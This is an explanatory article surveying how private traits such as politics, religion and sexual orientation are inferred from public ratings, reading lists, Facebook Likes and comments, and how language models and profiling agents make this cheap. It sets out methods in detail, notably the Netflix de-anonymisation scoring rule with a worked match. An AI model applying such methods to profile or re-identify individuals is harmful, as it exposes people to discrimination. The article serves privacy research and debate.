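# Inferring private traits from public ratings, reviews and reading lists with language models

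## What ratings and reading lists can reveal, and what is disputed

Attribute inference means guessing a trait that a person has not stated, such as political leaning, religion or a health condition, from other data about that person. That data can be as trivial as the film ratings, playlists, product reviews and reading lists that many people post on public websites. These correlate with traits that the people who post them never mention, and researchers have exploited the correlations for more than a decade. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt the same guesses without being trained for the task, and privacy researchers disagree about how much that matters.

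In an invented example, an American with the username "quietharbor" keeps a public shelf on Goodreads, a website where readers list and rate books. The shelf's sixty titles include a popular book on black holes, a field study of wolves, essays by an anthropologist, an introduction to philosophy, a history of modern architecture and two guides for parents of children with type 1 diabetes. None is about an election or a political party, and quietharbor has written no reviews. A visitor might still guess that the owner is a liberal graduate with a diabetic child. That guess could be wrong, because quietharbor might be a school librarian who votes Republican and bought the diabetes guides for work.

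### Disclosure, inference and re-identification

If quietharbor had written "as a lifelong Democrat, I found this chapter unfair" in a review, that would be disclosure, because the person stated the trait. A visitor who concludes from quietharbor's books about wolves and black holes that the account's owner votes Democratic is making an attribute inference. Re-identification means working out which person, or which other account, a nameless or pseudonymous record belongs to. For example, someone could re-identify quietharbor by noticing that an account under a real name on another site has the same sixty books with the same ratings. The match would reveal a name but not, by itself, how that person votes.

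People often confuse disclosure, inference and re-identification, but the differences have practical consequences. A person can delete a sentence that discloses a trait, but an inference may rest on thirty titles, none of which looks worth deleting. A pseudonym gives some protection against re-identification but none against inference, since an advertiser can target the account quietharbor without knowing its owner's name. A false match between two accounts often comes to light when other details don't fit, whereas a false guess about someone's religion may stay in a file for years with nobody to correct it. Once an investigator has matched a reading list to a named account, they can connect every guess from the list to that name and combine it with anything disclosed there.

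### Why tastes carry information about traits

Part of the explanation is what sociologists call homophily, meaning that contact between similar people occurs at a higher rate than between dissimilar ones (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001). In the American evidence reviewed in their paper, *Birds of a Feather*, race and ethnicity create the strongest divides, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender in roughly that order. In one national sample from the 1980s, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named anyone of another race. Whatever passes through personal networks tends to stay among similar people, so a novel that spreads by recommendation will reach some kinds of reader much sooner than others.

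Small differences can then grow. DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) searched four decades of the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, and found 14,436 statistically significant correlations involving lifestyle. For example, liberals preferred blues, reggae and jazz, while conservatives preferred gospel and country. Demographic traits left much of the link between lifestyle and politics unexplained, so the researchers built a simulation in which artificial people repeatedly meet, favour those who resemble them and adopt some of their opinions. Opinions with no intrinsic connection became correlated, and the cycle of selection and imitation greatly amplified even a very small influence of demographic background on those opinions.

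*Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (2022) also raises the possibility that a taste looks political only because of who tends to hold the politics. If liberals are more often educated and well-off, whatever such people drink will look like a liberal drink. A taste may also express a value. Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, used a representative national survey to confirm that American liberals do drink more lattes. According to a summary by Political Science Now, local availability, income and gender all predicted latte drinking, but none of them accounted for the political gap. Attitudes to globalisation explained the gap best.

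Someone who only wants to guess a trait can use a correlation without knowing its cause. There is conflicting evidence about how strong these correlations are for books and music.

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Millions of online book co-purchases reveal partisan differences*, mapped 1.3 million Amazon titles by which books customers bought together. They scored each scientific field from 0 (all its links to political books were to liberal ones) to 1 (all were to conservative ones). Zoology scored 0.21, astronomy 0.26, anthropology 0.32, philosophy 0.36 and architecture 0.39, while law and medicine fell slightly on the conservative side. These results give the visitor's hunch about quietharbor some support. Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra (2022), in *Millions of Co-purchases and Reviews Reveal the Spread of Polarization*, extended the approach to all kinds of Amazon products, using data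 from 1996 to 2014, and found cultural products four times more polarised than any other segment. Political scientists writing in Fortune (2026) reported that Democrats view Taylor Swift far more favourably than Republicans do, even after adjusting for age, gender and other demographic differences.

Praet, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *What's Not to Like?*, found much less. They used survey answers and Facebook page likes from more than 1,200 Americans to measure how far liking a page separated liberals, moderates and conservatives, on a scale where 0 means no separation. Political pages averaged 0.22 and pages about identity and religion 0.12. Arts and culture pages, which included writers and literature, averaged 0.07, music and films 0.06, and food 0.04.

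The two sets of findings can be reconciled because the studies looked at different groups. Shi and colleagues studied which books sell alongside political books, which in effect measures the tastes of people who buy political books. Their scores describe titles, not the probability that someone who owns a book about wolves is a liberal. Praet and colleagues studied people, many of them with little interest in politics, and found that those with strong ideologies and an interest in political news were the most likely to favour one-sided pages. They also had to exclude pages with fewer than 30 likes in their sample, and obscure tastes may well reveal more than popular ones. Together, the studies suggest that most cultural tastes are weak clues to most people's politics, but better clues for committed partisans.

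### Five books at even odds

Weak clues can add up. Suppose that half the people who keep shelves like quietharbor's are liberals, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and that 6% of liberals and 4% of everyone else own the book on black holes. The book is then 1.5 times as common among liberals. This figure is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a piece of evidence is among people with a trait than among people without it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This one book therefore moves the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

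Now give all five books the same ratio of 1.5:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6

Odds of 7.6 to 1 equal a probability of 7.6 / 8.6, or about 88%. Together, five clues that are each barely better than a coin toss seem to support a fairly confident inference.

The 88% figure is too high. Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the books are independent within each group, meaning that a liberal who owns one is no more likely than any other liberal to own the next, and likewise for everyone else. Real readers' choices are not independent in this way. Suppose one magazine recommended all five books, and everyone who owns one owns all five. Then 6% of liberals and 4% of others own the set, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability is 60%, the same as for a single book. If the five books fall into two such bundles, the ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the probability is 69%. The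 probability for an actual shelf will usually be between 60% and 88%, but nobody can tell where in that range without knowing which books tend to be owned together.

Books tend to cluster by shared readers. *Revisiting the relevance of traditional genres* (2023) linked books that shared readers among about 26,000 Goodreads users and measured the network's modularity, which is high when links are dense within clusters and sparse between them. Modularity was 0.30 for books people had read and 0.49 for books they had enjoyed. Praet and colleagues treat values above 0.3 as a good sign of real clusters.

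Television viewing shows how much combining many clues can improve a guess. In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) trained a statistical model to tell American liberals from conservatives, where chance alone would be right 50% of the time. In 2009, the most revealing single programme, *The O'Reilly Factor*, raised accuracy to 57%, and the full list of programmes a person watched raised it only to 71%. A simple majority vote of fifteen independent clues as good as that one programme would also reach 71%, so the other programmes must be much weaker clues, or clues that repeat each other, and probably both.

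The visitor can also go wrong by picking only five of the sixty books. If three others on the shelf are each 1.5 times as common among people who are not liberals, each divides the odds by 1.5, and the probability falls from 88% to 69% before any allowance for overlap.

### What a language model adds

Until recently, researchers estimated the likelihood ratios by collecting labelled users, people whose traits they already knew, and fitting a program to the differences between them. *SPARC* (2026) traces the practice for written text to classifiers that predicted authors' age and gender, such as those in a series of research competitions that began in 2013. Each new trait required new labels, and the program could not use a book as evidence if no labelled user had read it.

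Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that language models already learn the associations between culture and identity from training on text from across the web, so they need no purpose-made training data. Reviews, fan forums, interviews and newspaper columns contain a great deal about who reads what. A model trained on them can roughly estimate a reader's traits from an obscure title as readily as from a famous one, and may account for the fact that two books with the same circle of readers should not count as separate evidence.

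Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, formally define the task. Each user has some text and a set of true attribute values. An outsider passes the text to a pre-trained model, without altering the model, and gets back one guess per attribute. The outsider aims to maximise the expected number of correct guesses. Under this definition, the model's training data need not include anything about the user. This separates inference from memorisation, in which a model reproduces personal details from its training data, so removing someone's details from that data would not prevent the guess.

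Traits may be linked more often in text than they are in people, because writers repeat stereotypes that are funny or useful. Praet and colleagues cite research showing that people persistently exaggerate the differences between the parties. A model trained on such writing may get the direction of a clue right but badly misjudge its strength. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave models short demographic descriptions of 3,880 Czech survey respondents and added up the predicted votes to reconstruct a national election. They expressly did not assume that any individual prediction was accurate, because such predictions are noisy and systematically biased, and relied on the errors cancelling out across the population. Errors cannot cancel out this way in a prediction about one person, such as quietharbor.

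### How researchers score the guesses

To check a model's guesses, a study needs ground truth, meaning answers to score them against. For Debate.org, Lee and colleagues used the party that users had declared themselves. For Reddit, they had to rely on a proxy, which was the partisan forum whose members had welcomed a user's comments.

| | Model guesses "liberal" | Model guesses "not liberal" | Total |
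|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Not liberal | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the trait. Here 500 of 1,000 people are liberal, so the base rate is 50%, as in the earlier example. Precision is the share of the model's guesses that are right. The model guessed "liberal" 400 times and was right 300 times, so its precision is 75%. Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the model correctly identified, here 300 of 500 liberals, or 60%. A cautious model that guesses only when a shelf gives strong evidence will tend to have high precision and low recall.

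The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, by doubling their product and dividing by their sum. For the model in the table, it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or 0.67. A program that labels all 1,000 people liberal gets the same score, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. For this reason, many studies compute F1 separately for each group and average the two, which they call macro F1. The model in the table has a macro F1 of 0.70, and the program that labels everyone liberal has 0.33. Random guessing between two groups of equal size gives about 0.5.

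AUC (area under the curve) applies when a model gives each person a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen liberal has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-liberal. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a high value does not show how many of the people above a given cut-off have the trait.

### The positions in dispute

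People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much it matters. Some say that people's tastes have always revealed private traits. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026), a paper on music playlists, lists Facebook Likes, public ratings, emoji use and gaming records among the traces that earlier researchers had already tied to such traits, and someone impressed by that list may doubt that language models have changed much. Others answer that the effort needed to make a guess always mattered most. Scattered public facts used to be protected by the effort of collecting them, which is called practical obscurity, and inference with language models removes that effort. Still others think the danger is overstated because the guesses are too often wrong, especially for rare traits, where most of the people that even a good model flags may not have the trait.

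People who share one of these positions may still disagree about the law. Some think existing law is enough, because European Union law strictly protects data revealing political opinions, religious beliefs or health, and they read that protection as covering guesses. Others think existing law cannot be enough, because so much of it depends on what a person disclosed, to whom and on what terms, and quietharbor disclosed only a fondness for wolves. A third group would leave inference unrestricted, since journalists, researchers and curious neighbours routinely draw conclusions from public facts. They think the law should step in when someone uses a conclusion to do harm, such as refusing quietharbor a job.

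## The view that taste data always gave people away

Some people doubt that language models have changed much, and history supports them. The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* points out that marketers and computer forensic investigators were inferring undisclosed traits long before chatbots existed. The best-known experiments on ratings and other records of taste date from 2008 to 2013. The most famous, an attack on a file of Netflix ratings, was mainly about re-identification, and people who cite it as proof that tastes reveal politics often miss this.

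### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered a $1 million prize for improving its film recommendations. It released to contestants 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given between December 1999 and December 2005. It removed the subscribers' names but kept the date of each rating. Netflix assured subscribers that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find them in the file, because the file was only a small sample and the company had altered some of the data.

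Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this assurance was wrong. They found that an outsider needed to know very little about a subscriber, perhaps only what came up in a conversation about films at work, to find that person's row in the file, because few people have closely matching tastes. Even when the researchers ignored star ratings and dates and compared only which films people had rated, most subscribers' lists were no more than half the same as anyone else's in the file.

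A short calculation shows why a few ratings can be enough. Suppose that no other row agrees with more than a tenth of a subscriber's ratings, and that a searcher knows eight of those ratings, picked at random. The chance that a given wrong row matches all eight is at most 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. Across the whole file, the expected number of wrong matches is:

480,189 × 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.005

Narayanan and Shmatikov proved a general version of this result. The number of ratings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rows, so in this example a file ten times larger would require only one more rating. The five-book calculation for quietharbor went wrong because readers' choices are not independent. That dependence doesn't invalidate this result, because the randomness is in which ratings the searcher knows. But real searchers don't learn a random selection of ratings, and they get some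 details wrong, so the researchers needed a method that better tolerated both problems.

Their program compares the known ratings with every row in the file. For each known film, the program scores each row by how close its star rating and date are to the known ones. It then divides that score by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so films with fewer ratings count for more. The researchers write that knowing someone bought *The Dedalus Book of French Horror* is more useful than knowing they bought a Harry Potter book.

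Some row will always have the highest score, even if the person sought is not in the file, which left out about seven in eight Netflix subscribers. The program therefore reports a match only if the highest score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores of all the rows are spread. To test this rule, the researchers searched for a subscriber, deleted that subscriber's row and searched again. In most cases, the program found the row the first time and reported no match the second time.

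### A small worked match

Suppose that quietharbor also rates films on a public website, and that a visitor compares three of those ratings with a file without names, like Netflix's. The credit is e^(−gap/1.5) for the star rating, with the gap in stars, and e^(−gap/30) for the date, with the gap in days. An exact match on both scores 1 + 1 = 2, and a date a year off adds almost nothing. The weights below use base-10 logarithms, though any base would give the same result.

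| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Row 17 | Row 52 | Row 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Foreign drama | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Documentary | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 1.87 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Row 17 matches quietharbor exactly on the blockbuster and the documentary, and differs by one star and three days on the drama. Row 52 matches exactly on the blockbuster, has the same star rating for the drama but with dates a year apart, and has no rating for the documentary. Row 88 has the same star rating for the documentary but with dates a year apart, and differs by one star and a year on the blockbuster.

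If the standard deviation of the scores across the whole file is 0.1, row 17's lead of 1.14 is about 11 standard deviations, so the program returns it as the match. More than half of row 17's score comes from the documentary that only 100 people rated. If row 17 were not in the file, row 52 would lead row 88 by only 0.13, or 1.3 standard deviations, and the program would return no match.

Once the visitor knows that row 17 is quietharbor's, they can read every other rating in it, including those for films that quietharbor rated on Netflix but never mentioned in public.

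### How few ratings were enough

In Narayanan and Shmatikov's tests on the real file, eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of subscribers, even when two of the eight were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days out. With dates accurate to within three days, two ratings were enough for 68%. For the rest, two ratings still narrowed the candidates from 480,189 to the equivalent of about eight equally likely ones. Without dates, the searcher needed to know six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular to single out 84%. Ninety percent of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

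These figures apply only to people in the file. The researchers also took the "known" ratings from the file itself and added errors, instead of gathering them from real conversations or websites. The 99% figure therefore measures how distinctive people's ratings are, not how often a real searcher would succeed.

The researchers tested the attack with real outside information from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, often under their own names. IMDb's terms of service restricted automated collection, so they used data from only about fifty users. They found two strong matches. One user's best-matching Netflix row scored 28 standard deviations above the next best, mainly because of the ratings, and the other's scored 15 above, mainly because of the dates. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2.

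The researchers then read one of the two matched rows. They wrote that they could "immediately find his political orientation" from his strong opinions about *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary on Noam Chomsky. They also thought his ratings of *Jesus of Nazareth* and *The Gospel of John* supported strong guesses about his religious views. They did not report their conclusions about his politics or religion, and they had no way to check them. In the final version of the paper, they wrote only that the ratings "may" reveal his politics and that nobody should draw conclusions about a person from film preferences alone.

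The researchers thoroughly tested the program that re-identified people, but they did not test the attribute inference, which was done by two people reading a list of titles. The attack is therefore strong evidence that a list of films can identify someone, but very weak evidence about how accurately the list reveals that person's vote.

### Objections to the Netflix attack

The small number of matches drew criticism at once. Commenting on an early version of the paper, the editor of KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, pointed out that the researchers had found only two people among a few dozen, and suggested that the method might expose only an extreme few. Narayanan and Shmatikov agreed that the IMDb test was a proof of concept and did not show what share of IMDb users they could identify. But two matches is a stronger result than it looks, because the file covered only about one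 Netflix subscriber in eight. Even if all fifty IMDb users had been subscribers, only about six would probably have been in it.

A more serious weakness is that nobody confirmed either match. The researchers relied on the size of the gaps, which were far above the 1.5 their program required. A match that strong would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance, but this is a statistical argument and doesn't confirm the matches.

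Deleting some ratings or changing the dates would have made the attack on Netflix's data only slightly harder, because the method tolerates errors, according to *Anonymity and the Netflix Dataset*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. Netflix said it had altered the data, but apparently only slightly. Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained the rating histories of two acquaintances in the file and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier alterations would have spoiled the file for the contest.

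The researchers argued that even people who rate films publicly on IMDb have reason to mind, because they chose which opinions to publish and the attack exposes the others. They added that the damage lasts. If a subscriber called Alice is linked to her row in the Netflix data and later opens a new account under an invented name, she can never use it to discuss the films she rated on Netflix without risking a connection to her real identity.

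The attack was later cited in a lawsuit against Netflix, and researchers reran the method as recently as 2026. It relies on the idea that a few facts that don't identify someone individually can do so together. Narayanan and Shmatikov, who developed the attack, never presented this idea as new, and their retrospective *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019) traced it back at least 60 years. Earlier researchers had applied it to demographic details, because those were what databases held. Since 2008, others have identified people from credit card records, browsing histories and the places they visit.

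### Predicting gender from film ratings, and hiding it

Researchers can also predict a trait from a rating history without identifying the user. Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012), in *BlurMe*, showed that a recommender system could predict users' gender from their film ratings alone, as long as a relatively small number of other users had stated theirs. Gender is less sensitive than religion or politics, but many users state it, so researchers can check the predictions.

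Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), in *BlurM(or)e*, later rebuilt the experiment and reported the original figures beside their own. The data came from MovieLens, a film recommendation service, and contained about a million ratings by 6,040 users of known gender. Each user became a row of numbers, one per film, with 0 for films they had not rated. Weinsberg and colleagues' best all-round program was logistic regression, a standard method that learns a weight for each film and combines the weights into a probability. It was right for 80.2% of users, with an AUC of 0.85. Since 4,331 of the users were men, a program that called everyone a man would have been right 72% of the time, so the gain was modest. Another program used only which films each person had rated, without the stars, and still reached an AUC of 0.81, so people's choice of films apparently reveals their gender almost as well as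 their ratings do.

Weinsberg and colleagues also tried to hide gender. They used the learned weights to list the films most typical of each gender, then added invented ratings to each user's row for films on the opposite gender's list. When they started with the most typical films, the program's accuracy fell to 57.7% with 1% extra ratings, 17.3% with 5%, and 2.5% with 10%. The added ratings barely reduced the quality of the recommendations.

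Strucks and colleagues noticed that lowering a program's accuracy at guessing gender to 2.5% can reveal more than leaving the ratings unprotected. Anyone who knows the defence is in use can reverse the program's answers and be right 97.5% of the time. The defence was also easy to spot. In their reconstruction, the film *Persuasion* ended up with about ten times its original number of ratings.

Their improved version stops adding ratings to a film once its total has doubled, and removes some ratings from people who have rated at least 200 films. With 10% extra ratings, the program's accuracy fell to 19%. The changes are harder to notice, but someone who suspected them could reverse the guesses and be right 81% of the time, compared with 76% for the reconstructed program on the untouched data.

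The defence also depended on details that a defender doesn't control. When Strucks and colleagues rescaled the star ratings to run from 0 to 1 before training the program, the original defence lowered the program's accuracy only from 81% to 70%. This smaller drop protects people better, because 70% is slightly worse than calling everyone a man and reversing the answers would not help.

Meanwhile, prediction methods also improved. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) designed a recommender that infers a user's private trait by choosing which items to ask them to rate, while appearing only to learn their tastes. Someone who rates whatever the service suggests would unknowingly help it infer that trait.

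### Facebook Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) did more than any other study to spread the idea that trivial preferences reveal serious traits. It used Facebook Likes rather than ratings or reviews. People clicked Like to endorse pages about musicians, films, brands and much else, and at the time their Likes were public by default.

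The researchers had data on 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality. The volunteers had liked 55,814 pages in total, and each person had an average of 170 Likes and a median of 68. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each page, and put a 1 wherever a person had liked a page. They then used singular value decomposition, which replaces thousands of overlapping columns with a small number of summary scores. Each score captures a pattern of pages that the same people tend to like. This deals with part of the problem that quietharbor's five books raised, since ten pages with the same fans no longer count as ten separate clues.

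For most traits, the researchers kept 100 summary scores per person and used logistic regression to predict the trait from them. They divided the volunteers into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. They used what people had written on their Facebook profiles to label 9,752 users by politics and 18,833 by religion. For sexual orientation, they used the profile field that stated which gender a person was interested in.

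| Groups compared | Share in the smaller group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 35% | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 10% | 0.82 |
| Gay and straight men | 4.3% | 0.88 |
| Gay and straight women | 2.4% | 0.75 |

The study's labels limit what its results show. Kosinski and colleagues called the political groups liberals and conservatives when introducing the data but Democrats and Republicans when reporting the results. The religious comparison included only Christians and Muslims, so it does not show that Likes can separate believers from atheists, or Catholics from Baptists. The label for sexual orientation covered only people who had filled in that profile field, and a gay man hiding his orientation would presumably have left it blank or entered something false. The study therefore could not test whether the method works on such men, who have the most to lose from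 a correct guess.

People also misread the headline figure of 88%, which is an AUC and measures only how well the program ranks people. Science News reported that the computer had correctly identified gay men 88% of the time. The share of flagged men who are actually gay depends heavily on the base rate, and only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay.

Even with these qualifications, users could not have hidden that they were gay just by avoiding pages about being gay. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked such pages. The program worked mainly from popular pages that were only moderately informative, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. In tests on traits such as age and gender, even one randomly chosen Like noticeably improved the predictions, although each further Like added less.

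Sinan Aral, a researcher at New York University who studies how information spreads through social networks, told Science News that the methods were sound but lacked a comparison. He asked whether he could predict someone's politics just as well from only their age, state and gender. He also noted that the volunteers enjoyed online tests and didn't mind sharing information, so they might not resemble other Facebook users. The volunteers' average age was 25.6, and 62% were women.

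Six years later, *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) gave part of an answer. The study recruited 2,623 Americans whose incomes were representative of the country. Their Likes and status updates together predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding them to a range of demographic facts explained a further 6% to 16% of the variation in income, so the Facebook data contained information about income that the demographic facts did not. But the study didn't examine politics, and it used people's own writing as well as their Likes, so Aral's question about political affiliation stayed open.

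### What public recommendations leak

In all these studies, the clues were things a person had rated or liked. But a website can also expose people through statistics that don't name anyone. *You Might Also Like*, a 2011 paper by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, examined the lists that shops and other sites display beside an item, such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought". It showed that changes in these lists can reveal an individual's purchases.

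Suppose quietharbor's public shelf contains several obscure books, and a website publishes a list of related titles for each. A guide to living with bipolar disorder then moves up the lists for five of those books at once. Few people own all five, so quietharbor has most likely just acquired the guide, even though it never appeared on the public shelf. The method works best for people with unusual tastes, because thousands of readers influence the list for a bestseller.

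On LibraryThing, a website where people catalogue their books, the researchers could make 58 inferences per user and be right half the time, or make 6 and be right 90% of the time. They followed only three users, all unusually active, for four months. On Hunch, a recommendation website that asked people questions about themselves, five volunteers each kept five answers secret, and the researchers recovered a third of these, about eight in total, without any errors.

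To test the idea on a larger scale, they built a recommender much like Amazon's and ran it on the Netflix Prize ratings. For sufficiently active users, they could infer 4.5% of all transactions with 90% accuracy. They had no purchase records to check their inferences about Amazon customers. Their program produced 290,182 of these inferences in a month, but only 787 were based on at least five known items. Their best evidence was a few customers who later reviewed the inferred item. In one case, an older R&B album rose in the lists for three items that a customer had reviewed, its sales rank jumped on the same day, and she reviewed it within two months.

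Most of these inferences covered a small part of a person's history, and many were wrong. Calandrino and colleagues replied that one correct guess can reveal a medical condition or a political affiliation. They also argued that wrong guesses offer less protection than they seem to, because saying that the computer made a mistake is little help against an insurer that sets prices by risk or an employer who is already prejudiced.

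### What the older methods needed

All these methods worked from structured data, in which every film, page or book had an identifier and each person's history was a list of identifiers. None could use a sentence in a review explaining why someone hated a film.

They also needed something to compare that data with. Narayanan and Shmatikov could name people only because the same people had left ratings on two services and Netflix had released half a million records. BlurMe's predictions relied on users who had stated their gender, and Kosinski and colleagues had data from thousands of people who had stated their politics or religion. Calandrino and colleagues needed part of a person's history and had to record how the lists changed over weeks or months. A company with its own customer database could easily meet some of these requirements, but a landlord or a suspicious relative usually could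 not.

The historical argument is right that tastes were identifying and informative long before language models, so it is wrong to say that ratings used to be harmless. But it does not follow that everyone could exploit them. Calandrino and colleagues needed no labelled users, but they were recovering purchases and answers that a website had already recorded. Of the researchers who inferred unstated traits from tastes, only Narayanan and Shmatikov did so without labelled users. They read through a stranger's list of films themselves, and relied on their own knowledge of what kind of person tends to have strong feelings about a Chomsky documentary.

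## The view that cheap inference ends practical obscurity

Few people have a reason to study a stranger's film ratings as closely as Narayanan and Shmatikov did. Several computer scientists connected with ETH Zurich argue that this lack of interest was most people's main protection online, and that language models are removing it. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation".

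Their argument holds even if a model is no better than a person at guessing private traits. Suppose that a model interprets quietharbor's bookshelf exactly as well as a good private detective would, and makes the same mistakes. The detective charges by the hour, so nobody hires one to find out how a stranger votes. If running the model costs a fraction of a cent per shelf, somebody may run it on every shelf on Goodreads. Quietharbor is then much more likely to be the subject of a guess, even though quietharbor has published nothing new and the guess is no more accurate. It is therefore no objection that a skilled person could always have made the same guess, because that is one of the argument's premises.

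### Practical obscurity in the courts

The term "practical obscurity" became known through a dispute about criminal records. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American association that defends journalists' rights, asked the FBI for the rap sheet of a businessman called Charles Medico, which would list his arrests, charges and convictions. Most such events are on public record in the files of a particular court or police station, so the journalists argued that Medico had little privacy left to protect.

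In 1989, the US Supreme Court held in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* that people have a privacy interest in keeping scattered records obscure, even though each record is public. It reasoned that searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country is very different from reading one computerised summary. The FBI could therefore refuse to release such a summary.

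The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly in *Google Spain* (2014), though without using the American term. In 1998, the newspaper La Vanguardia had printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The court ruled that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the page lawfully and keeps it online. It reasoned partly that searching for a name gives anyone a structured overview of that person's life, assembled from facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. The right to have links removed has limits, for example when the person has a role in public life.

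Both courts were considering recorded facts, such as an arrest or an auction, and the effort of collecting them. Collecting the sixty titles on Quietharbor's shelf takes little effort because they are already on one page. Interpreting them was harder, since somebody had to read the titles and know what sort of person tends to own such books. Practical obscurity applies to a bookshelf only if it covers the effort of interpreting facts as well as collecting them.

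### Inference from Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of whether ready-made language models can infer personal traits from what people write, and it measured the cost of interpretation alone. The researchers randomly sampled 520 public profiles from Reddit, a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits. The profiles contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from 381 subreddits where people were likely to mention personal details. The test covered eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. It did not cover politics, religion or health.

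The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles themselves instead of paying contractors, to protect the users. When they could work out an attribute, they recorded its value and rated their certainty and the difficulty from 1 to 5. They could see which subreddit each comment came from, and for the hardest cases they could use a search engine but not a language model. They produced 1,184 labels and kept the 1,066 with a certainty of at least 3.

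The researchers had usable answers for about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The accuracy figures cover only that quarter, and they measure agreement with a careful reader's judgement rather than with the users' own statements.

The researchers then gave the comments, without the subreddit names, to nine models and asked for three ranked guesses per attribute. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses matched 97.8% of the labels for sex and 62.5% of those for income. The 86.2% for location is more impressive than the figure for sex, because the model had to name a place instead of choosing from a few options. Accuracy also rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest.

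One of the paper's illustrations shows how such an inference works. The researchers invented the comment, as they did all their published examples, but kept it close to real ones. A user complains about a nasty intersection on their commute, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment doesn't name a place, but GPT-4 answered "Melbourne", in three steps that a person could follow:

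1. A hook turn is a right turn that a driver makes from the left side of the road, which keeps the middle clear for trams.
2. Drivers mostly encounter this manoeuvre in Melbourne.
3. The words "my commute" and "always" suggest someone who lives there, not a tourist.

The phrase is strong evidence because hardly anyone outside Melbourne would write it. Suppose that one Reddit user in 500 lives in Melbourne, and that people there are 5,000 times as likely as others to complain about hook turns on their commute. By Bayes' rule, the phrase raises the odds that a user lives there from 1 to 499 to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Each of quietharbor's five books had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so matching the phrase would take 21 independent books of this kind. Results from written comments may therefore overstate what a model could infer from a bare list of titles.

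A human reader could have made the inference in the example, since a Melbourne driver would recognise the clue at once and anyone else could look it up. GPT-4 was more accurate on labels for which people had often needed a search engine than on labels one step easier, which needed more reasoning but less looking up. This fits the economic argument, because much of the model's advantage came from already knowing many obscure facts that would each take a human reader a few minutes to find.

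Staab and colleagues estimated that the model needed 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that human labellers did. The labellers spent an average of 13 minutes on each profile, so the model would take about three seconds. At these rates, 100,000 profiles would take people about 21,500 hours, or eleven years of full-time work for one person, and the model about 90 hours. The researchers took the comments from an existing archive, so their figures show that interpretation has become cheaper and faster but leave out the time and money needed to collect material about a particular person.

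### Dossiers on volunteers

The newer study by Paleka and colleagues includes that cost. They built an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly decides what to do next, such as which page to open. Given a person's name and enough detail to tell them apart from namesakes, it writes a dossier from sources that anyone can query online. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reported that these sources included social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases. Some of the databases search material from past data leaks, so the agent could use information its subjects never chose to publish.

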